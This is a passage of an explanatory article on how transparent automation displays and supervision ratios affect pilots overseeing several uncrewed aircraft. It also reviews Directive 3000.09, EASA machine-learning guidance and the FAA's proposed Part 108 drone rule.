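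The superactive version allowed the highest fan-out, the number of vehicles an operator can keep running acceptably, but did not produce the best decisions. According to Chen and colleagues' 2010 review, its users perceived and understood the situation best but were not the best at projecting what would happen next, and they mistakenly destroyed more targets than users of the less automated versions. Fan-out can therefore rise even as the operator lets more bad actions through.

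The limit also depends heavily on the task. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which people controlled from one to 12 uncrewed aircraft. In another experiment, people could redirect up to 16 missiles before their performance suffered. These tasks were simpler than supervising a jet that interprets broad directives, so neither result shows that a pilot could manage eight such jets.

### Knowing when to look

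*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common formulas overestimated how many robots people managed. It suggests that this is partly because the formulas leave out how people decide when to check a robot. In the paper's model, the robots' abilities set an upper limit on how many an operator can manage, and operators manage fewer the more they misjudge those abilities.

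In the example, each jet can fly unattended for 240 seconds. A pilot who checks each one after 120 seconds can handle only 120 / 60 + 1 = 3 jets. A pilot who waits 400 seconds leaves a jet in trouble for 160 seconds. Both pilots' trust is poorly calibrated, and a display could help by showing an estimate of when each jet will next need a decision.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It found, through mathematical analysis and simulation, that the largest workable team is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. In its simulations, robots surveyed an area much faster when a scheduling algorithm chose which robot the person helped next than when the person helped them in order of request. These results may be compatible with the less optimistic ones, since people can fall short of what good scheduling makes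 possible. An uncrewed jet's software could order its requests by urgency without giving the pilot anything more to read.

### Why quick decisions in the laboratory may not settle the matter

In the pooled experiments on choosing between two vehicles, students made correct decisions faster with the more transparent display. If pilots supervising several jets did too, transparency would raise fan-out. For instance, shortening each interaction from 60 seconds to 50 would raise it from 5 to 5.8.

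But the students never faced more than one decision at a time, and the researchers measured only how long they took to make it. A pilot supervising several jets must also notice which one needs attention, remember what it was doing and later return to the others. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching tasks slowed people's responses by several seconds. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that part of the interaction time was spent understanding an aircraft's situation again, but they could not measure how much.

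Transparency could make switching between aircraft easier or harder. A pilot who returns to a jet after three minutes might catch up faster with a display of the jet's goal and reasons, or might have to reread the whole display each time. To find out which, researchers would need to give people several vehicles whose demands overlap, and measure waiting times and how much wrong advice people accept.

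### Drawing constraints as shapes

Designers can reduce how much an operator has to read by replacing numbers with shapes. An ecological interface draws the limits on what a system can do, so the operator can see whether a plan stays within them without calculating it. Kilgore and Voshell (2014) apply this approach to teams of uncrewed vehicles and argue that it makes highly automated vehicles more transparent.

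The jet in the earlier reroute example is 120 nautical miles from its search area. If it flew there directly, it would arrive with 300 kg more fuel than it needs. At the burn rate in that example, this is enough for another 90 nautical miles, so its route can be up to 210 nautical miles long.

A display could show this limit as an ellipse with the jet at one focus and the search area at the other. The distances from any point on the ellipse to the two foci add up to 210 miles. If the jet turns only once on the way, it will have enough fuel if it turns inside the ellipse, which extends about 86 miles to each side of the direct route. The pilot can check this at a glance. A route with several turns could stay inside the ellipse and still be too long, so the display would also need to mark the point where the fuel margin runs out.

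The shape is only as accurate as the data used to draw it. If the software underestimated the headwind, it would draw a clear boundary in the wrong place. Four overlapping ellipses might also be harder to read than four fuel figures. The shape also can't show whether the jet is searching the right valley.

Kilgore and Voshell's design strategies are not in themselves evidence that pilots would make better decisions. Cummings and Mitchell's experiment is an indirect test, because the timeline showed the same schedule as the table but let operators compare times by eye. Interaction times did not differ significantly between the two. However, with three people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit, and a timeline shows only some of the constraints that a full ecological interface would.

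### Letting the operator choose the detail

Another option is to show a simple display and let the operator ask for more detail. Wang (2023), in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, provides some evidence that more detail is not always better. In a simulated search-and-rescue task with uncrewed aircraft, people rated the display as more transparent as it became more detailed, but gave the most detailed version a lower rating. Decisions made with that version were the slowest but also the most accurate, so a designer who relied on the ratings would have rejected the display that most improved accuracy.

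In two 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues tested letting people choose what detail to see. The researchers thought people might study information more carefully if they had asked for it, because the expected-value account of checking implies that people who ask for information consider it valuable.

In the first experiment, 73 students rated each mission's difficulty after the six-second preview and then chose low or high transparency. They chose high transparency on 39% of missions, which they had rated harder on average (5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10) than the others (3.9). They were not significantly more likely to choose high transparency for high-risk missions than for low-risk ones.

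In the second experiment, 88 students began each mission with low transparency and could add the rest with one click. They did so on 43% of missions. Individuals differed widely in both experiments:

| Use of high transparency | First experiment (73 students) | Second experiment (88 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 | 21 |
| On some missions | 57 | 55 |
| On every mission | 4 | 12 |

The students were no more accurate when they could choose the level of detail than when the display was fixed at either level. In the first experiment, they also reported a higher workload when they could choose, although that block of missions was only half as long as the one with fixed displays. In the second experiment, which measured workload after every mission, they reported no such increase.

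These results don't show that the students should have requested more detail. They chose it for missions they found harder, so comparing their accuracy with and without it would be unfair. The experiments were also a weak test of whether choosing when to see more detail helps, because even constant high transparency had brought no significant overall gain in sensitivity.

A more basic problem is that the automation can get hard decisions right and easy ones wrong. It may handle a complicated route correctly but overlook a single rain symbol on an easy one. An operator who looks for more detail only when a decision seems difficult will miss the error on the easy route.

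Letting the pilot choose when to see more detail might still save time when there are several aircraft. If the pilot in the fan-out example opened the detailed display for 41% of decisions, the average interaction would take about 68 seconds instead of 80, and the fan-out would be 4.5 instead of 4. But deciding when to open it would also take some of the pilot's attention.

### Displays that adjust themselves

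Software could decide for the operator how much information to display. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a system that estimates a person's trust and workload from their behaviour and changes the display accordingly. They tested it in an online game in which a robot surveyed buildings for gunmen and advised the player whether to wear light or heavy armour when searching each one.

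Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour. A player who wore light armour in a building with gunmen lost another 20 seconds to injury. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time. With low transparency, players saw only the robot's report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot detected, and high transparency added both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building.

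The researchers used data from 196 players to build a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a model in which a hidden state changes from step to step with certain probabilities, and the system sees only indirect signs of it. Here the hidden state was whether the player's trust and workload were each low or high. For each building, the system works as follows:

1. It starts with its current estimate of how likely it is that trust is high and that workload is high.
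2. It combines this with the robot's new recommendation and whether the last one was right.
3. It selects the level of transparency with the best expected result.
4. It uses the player's response to update the estimates. Agreement with the robot is a sign of high trust, and a slow response is a sign of high workload.

In the fitted model, a player with high trust disagrees with the robot about 2% of the time, and a player with low trust almost always disagrees. Suppose the system puts the chance of high trust at 60% and the player then rejects the advice. The chance of high trust falls to

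(0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 1.00) ≈ 0.03

"Trust" in this model therefore means little more than agreement with the robot's recommendations. If a player trusts the robot in general but rejects one recommendation because the thermal images contradict it, the system can barely distinguish that player from one who distrusts the robot altogether.

To decide which level of transparency is best, the system weighs good decisions against quick ones:

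total reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

Both rewards are negative because they count seconds lost. The weight ζ (zeta) sets the importance of good decisions. With ζ at 0.50, the system never chose high transparency, because the images took too long to study. At 0.91 and 0.95, it chose high transparency when the player's trust was very likely to be high, to discourage the player from following bad advice.

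Akash and colleagues then tested the system in two further studies, with 197 players after exclusions. Players made the best decisions with constant high transparency, but responded faster with constant low or medium transparency. The self-adjusting displays fell between constant low and constant high transparency on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, players made better decisions than with constant medium transparency but took longer. Designers could therefore use the system to set the balance between speed and accuracy, but the studies did not show that they could maximize both at once.

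The game also made the robot's advice unusually poor. When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so players who followed the advice lost an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, whereas they always lost 7 seconds in heavy armour. Players who ignored the robot and always wore heavy armour would therefore have lost less time in searches and injuries than players who followed every recommendation. Detailed evidence is especially valuable in such a game, and might matter less with an aid whose advice is worth following.

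With several aircraft, the behavioural signs would be harder to interpret. A pilot may respond slowly about one jet only because they are busy with another, or agree with the advice because it is good. If the software misread these signs, it could remove the reasoning from the display just when the pilot needed it. Pilots might also find a constantly changing display confusing, and the researchers acknowledge that their model, built from data on fixed displays, does not account for this.

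In a second study, Wang also adjusted the display's level of detail to the operator's trust. Trust grew about as fast as with the most detailed display and levelled off at about the same point, even though the operator did not always see every detail. This is promising for managing how much information people receive, but growing trust is an improvement only if the automation is trustworthy.

### Asking for help and commanding groups

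A robot that asks for attention when it needs it could spare the operator from constantly watching it. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied this with 11 students who supervised a simulated robot collecting objects from shelves while they tracked a moving target with a mouse. The robot either tried to collect the object itself, which the student could interrupt, or stopped and asked the student to take over.

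Students who interrupted the robot always missed their goal on the tracking task. When the robot asked for help, they could finish tracking first, because they knew the robot would not move until they took control. The researchers used these data to design a policy for when the robot should ask, and in a second experiment most participants did better with this policy than with a simpler one.

The robot's requests for help did little damage to students' trust. In the researchers' model, a student's trust after each attempt is 0.92 times its previous value plus an amount that depends on the outcome. For a hard object, this amount is 0.78 if the robot succeeds, 0.52 if it asks for help and −0.43 if it fails. A trust score of 7 would therefore rise to about 7.2 after a success, stay at almost 7 after a request and fall to about 6.0 after a failure.

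An uncrewed jet cannot stop in mid-air, but it could circle in a safe area while it waits for the pilot. Detecting when it needs help is harder. The robot's hard cases were easy to identify because an obstacle blocked its direct path to the object. If the jet's software misreads the situation, it may not send a request, and a pilot who has come to rely on those requests may not be watching.

Pilots could also command aircraft in groups. If one 60-second interaction were enough for a group of four jets, the pilot in the fan-out example could in theory direct five groups, or 20 jets. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found in three experiments on teams of people and robots that group commands were necessary for controlling large numbers of robots, but made it harder for the operator to observe and direct individual ones.

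Suppose a pilot supervises eight jets in two groups, and the display shows only each group's goal and progress. If one jet turns away from its group because it has misread the radar, the group may still appear to be on schedule. Even a pilot who notices may have to separate that jet from the others before correcting it. Group commands are therefore safer when automatic limits prevent each jet's most dangerous errors and the display singles out any jet that departs from its group's plan.

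## What military and civil aviation rules require

Aviation and defence authorities have written only some of the arguments for transparency into rules. The US military has a binding directive on the interfaces of autonomous weapons. Europe has detailed guidance that is not yet law, and the main US rule on automated civil drones was still a proposal in early December 2026.

### Directive 3000.09

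The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed aircraft piloted on board or remotely. Above all, it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not specify what level of human judgement is appropriate, and it does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander can also exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. When the Pentagon issued the current version, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon but "lays out requirements" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

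For decisions about engaging targets, the directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives feedback on the system's status, and that provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Status is level 1 information in the SAT model. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand, audit and explain. Those people could be engineers or investigators, so this clause does not guarantee that an operator sees the reasons for a recommendation before acting on it.

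A requirement to display the system's status would probably not have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot system could have met it by clearly displaying its mistaken classification.

The directive relies mainly on other measures to prevent such errors. The services must test weapons realistically, against an enemy who adapts, and train the people who operate them. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get operator input. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but some defensive weapons are exempt if a person supervises them. The exemption covers the defence of crewed bases against sudden attack, which is close to what the Patriot batteries were doing. Realistic tests would be a good time to count how often operators stop a wrong engagement, but the directive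 does not require that count for approval.

The directive also covers only part of the supervisor's job. If the F-22 pilot in the October 2026 test had approved a detour around a storm for the YFQ-44A, the clause on engaging targets would not have affected what the display showed. Whether the directive covers software that helps choose targets is less clear. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Otherwise, the maker of a planning aid might argue that the aid is not a weapon system, even if pilots depend on it to choose what to attack. An article in Just Security recommends tightening the directive's definitions rather than overhauling them, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

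The directive may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, and no new version appears to have come out since, so the 2023 text is the latest known version.

### European guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a long concept paper on machine learning, meaning software that learns from data instead of following rules that people wrote. EASA regulates civil aviation, so the guidance would not apply to an uncrewed jet supervised by a fighter pilot, but it gives much more detail than the US directive about what a person should be able to understand.

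The guidance sorts systems by how they share work with the person. The examples below imagine a civil cargo aircraft with a storm ahead.

| Class | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | The system gathers or analyses information | It marks the storm on the map |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | The system supports a decision that the person makes | It proposes a detour to the west |
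| 2A: cooperation | The system decides and acts within a division of tasks fixed in advance, to help the person reach their goal | The pilot has assigned it weather avoidance, and it flies the detour |
| 2B: collaboration | Both work towards a shared goal and can change who does what | It weighs fuel against delay with the pilot, then offers to take over another task |

Level 1 is assistance and Level 2 is teaming. This guidance does not cover a third level, advanced automation, in which the person has little or no part in decisions. A civil aircraft that interpreted broad directives would probably fall into Level 2, where the person no longer chooses every action.

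EASA distinguishes explanations for developers and investigators from "operational explainability", which means giving the user understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produces its results, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. A company seeking approval would first identify which outputs need an explanation. It would then fit each explanation to the task, the user's expertise and the time available, and let the user ask for more.

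The company also has to ensure that the system's explanations are valid, which would rule out a display that attributes a turn to a storm when the network made it for another reason. The system should indicate how reliable its output is, and the company should monitor whether conditions remain within those the system was designed for. This monitoring can catch an altitude or temperature outside the design limits, but it is less likely to catch an unfamiliar situation in which every measured value looks normal.

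The guidance therefore covers reasoning and uncertainty as well as status. It is less definite about predicted outcomes. Collaboration requires the person and the system to share an understanding of the situation, which would be difficult without sharing forecasts, but a company does not have to attach a forecast to every output.

EASA also comes closer than the Pentagon to requiring that transparency help users in practice. Its guidance says an explanation should help the user judge whether the system's output is appropriate, so a company could not fully meet the guidance by displaying a technically correct explanation that nobody can use. But the guidance sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that users must reject, and pilots who pass a test of whether they understand a display could still follow its bad advice when busy.

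The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has begun to turn its approach into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA describes it as a response to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

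That part of the Act names automation bias. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. These duties apply to aviation indirectly, through EASA's rules. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias.

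The 2025 proposal is the first step. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as its approach to trustworthiness, alongside a proposed third issue of the concept paper. Companies can design to these texts, but the details could change before the texts become binding.

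### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Part 108, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in August 2025, would let companies routinely fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), too far away for the operator to see them. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists package delivery, agriculture and aerial surveying among the uses. The drones would fly no higher than 400 feet above the ground.

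Two people would share responsibility for these flights. An operations supervisor would answer for overall safety and for whether staff had enough training (Autonomy Global, 2025). A flight coordinator would have "tactical oversight" of the aircraft, according to Pilot Institute, a training company that compares the role to a pilot in command but without the formal certification that crewed aviation requires. Coordinators would give high-level commands through the automation instead of controlling the drone directly, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

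This proposal takes a different view of the person's role. According to a passage quoted by DroneXL (2025), the drone industry has come "to rely on technology rather than human interaction or intervention" for safe flight. If the automation and its limits keep a small drone safe, the coordinator has fewer errors to catch and needs less insight into the software. This approach is more plausible for a delivery drone on a planned route than for a combat aircraft, because designers can define more of the drone's possible errors in advance.

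DLA Piper reports that trade groups and many operators objected to losing traditional manual control. DroneUp, a drone company, opposes replacing the remote pilot with a coordinator, and wants more thorough training and a title that makes the responsibility clearer. Those changes could help a coordinator recognise a problem, but even a well-trained coordinator needs to know what the drone is doing and be able to change it.

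Pilot Institute says one coordinator could monitor several drones at once. The proposal's caps limit how many drones a company can fly at a time, without setting a ratio of people to aircraft. A company with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, could fly up to 100 delivery drones, or 25 for uses such as agriculture and surveying, according to DroneLife (2025).

Suppose that each of 100 drones needs the coordinator for 30 seconds an hour. One coordinator would be busy 83% of the time, above the 70% at which performance fell in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. Staying at 70% would mean at most 84 drones, or 63 if a more detailed display added ten seconds to each interaction. Requests would also come in bunches. If a storm made 20 drones ask for help at once, the last would wait nine and a half minutes.

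The FAA's proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), is "performance-based", meaning that it sets results for companies to achieve and leaves much of the method to them. Its glossary includes a drone's "state of health" and "conformance monitoring", which checks whether a drone is keeping to its planned airspace. Both concern the drone's status. From this information, a coordinator can learn that a drone has left its route, but not why it left or where it will go next. The proposal does not appear to impose a general duty to show the automation's reasoning or uncertainty, or to prove that coordinators reject its mistakes.

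Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that, under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to these drones in some circumstances. If a drone's sensors also missed such an aircraft, the coordinator's screen could look clear while the two were about to collide, and an explanation of the drone's reasoning would not help. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026, and a later report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

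The rule was not final on 3 December 2026. Ryan reports that it had been under White House review since 10 July, and that the FAA's legal deadline was 7 December.

### What each text requires

| Text | Legal force in late 2026 | What the person must be shown | Evidence that people reject wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the US military; update ordered | Status | Realistic testing, but no required measure |
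| EASA guidance | Not binding; related rules proposed | Status, reasoning and uncertainty; predicted outcomes where the task needs them | Explanations must help users judge outputs, but no required rejection rate |
| Part 108 | Proposed | Apparently status only | Apparently none |

In the earlier example of a reroute around a storm, a display that met only a status requirement could show "Turning west; systems normal". Under EASA's approach, the person might also see the reason for the turn and how far to trust the radar data behind it.

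### General rules and tests of their effect

All three texts leave most of the display's design to the manufacturer, with good reason. There is no time to display an explanation when a system pulls a fighter out of a dive, but there may be several minutes when a system plans a route. A rule requiring both systems to display reasons, forecasts and margins of error would burden the fighter pilot with text and might still leave out what the pilot using the route planner needs. Detailed rules also become outdated. For example, a requirement to list the rules behind a decision would not work for a neural network.

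The opposite risk with generally worded rules is that a company could comply without making anyone safer. A manufacturer could install an understandable display and train pilots to read it, yet those pilots might accept as much bad advice as before. In the pooled experiments on choosing between two vehicles, the fuller display did not reliably help participants reject wrong advice, though an inspector who checked only that the information was there would have approved the display.

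General principles can also fail earlier, if people do not apply them. In October 2026, the GAO published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

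Those principles come from a 2021 memo, which is not binding in the way that Directive 3000.09 is. Ten projects are also too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The survey is still a reason to doubt that broad principles will shape a cockpit display unless someone is responsible for checking that they do.

A regulator could leave the design open and test the result. Suppose that a rule required evidence that pilots reject at least 90% of dangerous proposals. If they rejected exactly 90%, the chance that they would reject 29 in a row is

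0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If pilots rejected all 29 dangerous proposals, the test would therefore support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level, provided the results were independent. A test that allowed one mistake would need 46.

Dangerous proposals would have to be rare, or the pilots would be unrealistically alert. If 1% of proposals were dangerous, a test with 29 dangerous ones would need 2,900 proposals, or about 97 hours at two minutes each. Twenty-nine pilots could each do a session of just over three hours, with one dangerous proposal at an unpredictable point. The regulator would also have to count how many good proposals the pilots accepted, since a pilot who rejected everything would catch every dangerous one.

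Such a test would apply to a display of text, shapes or sounds, so it would preserve the main advantage of general rules. But it would cover only the errors someone thought to include. A manufacturer could pick obvious ones, so the regulator or an independent tester should choose them, and should include some for which the software gives a convincing reason.
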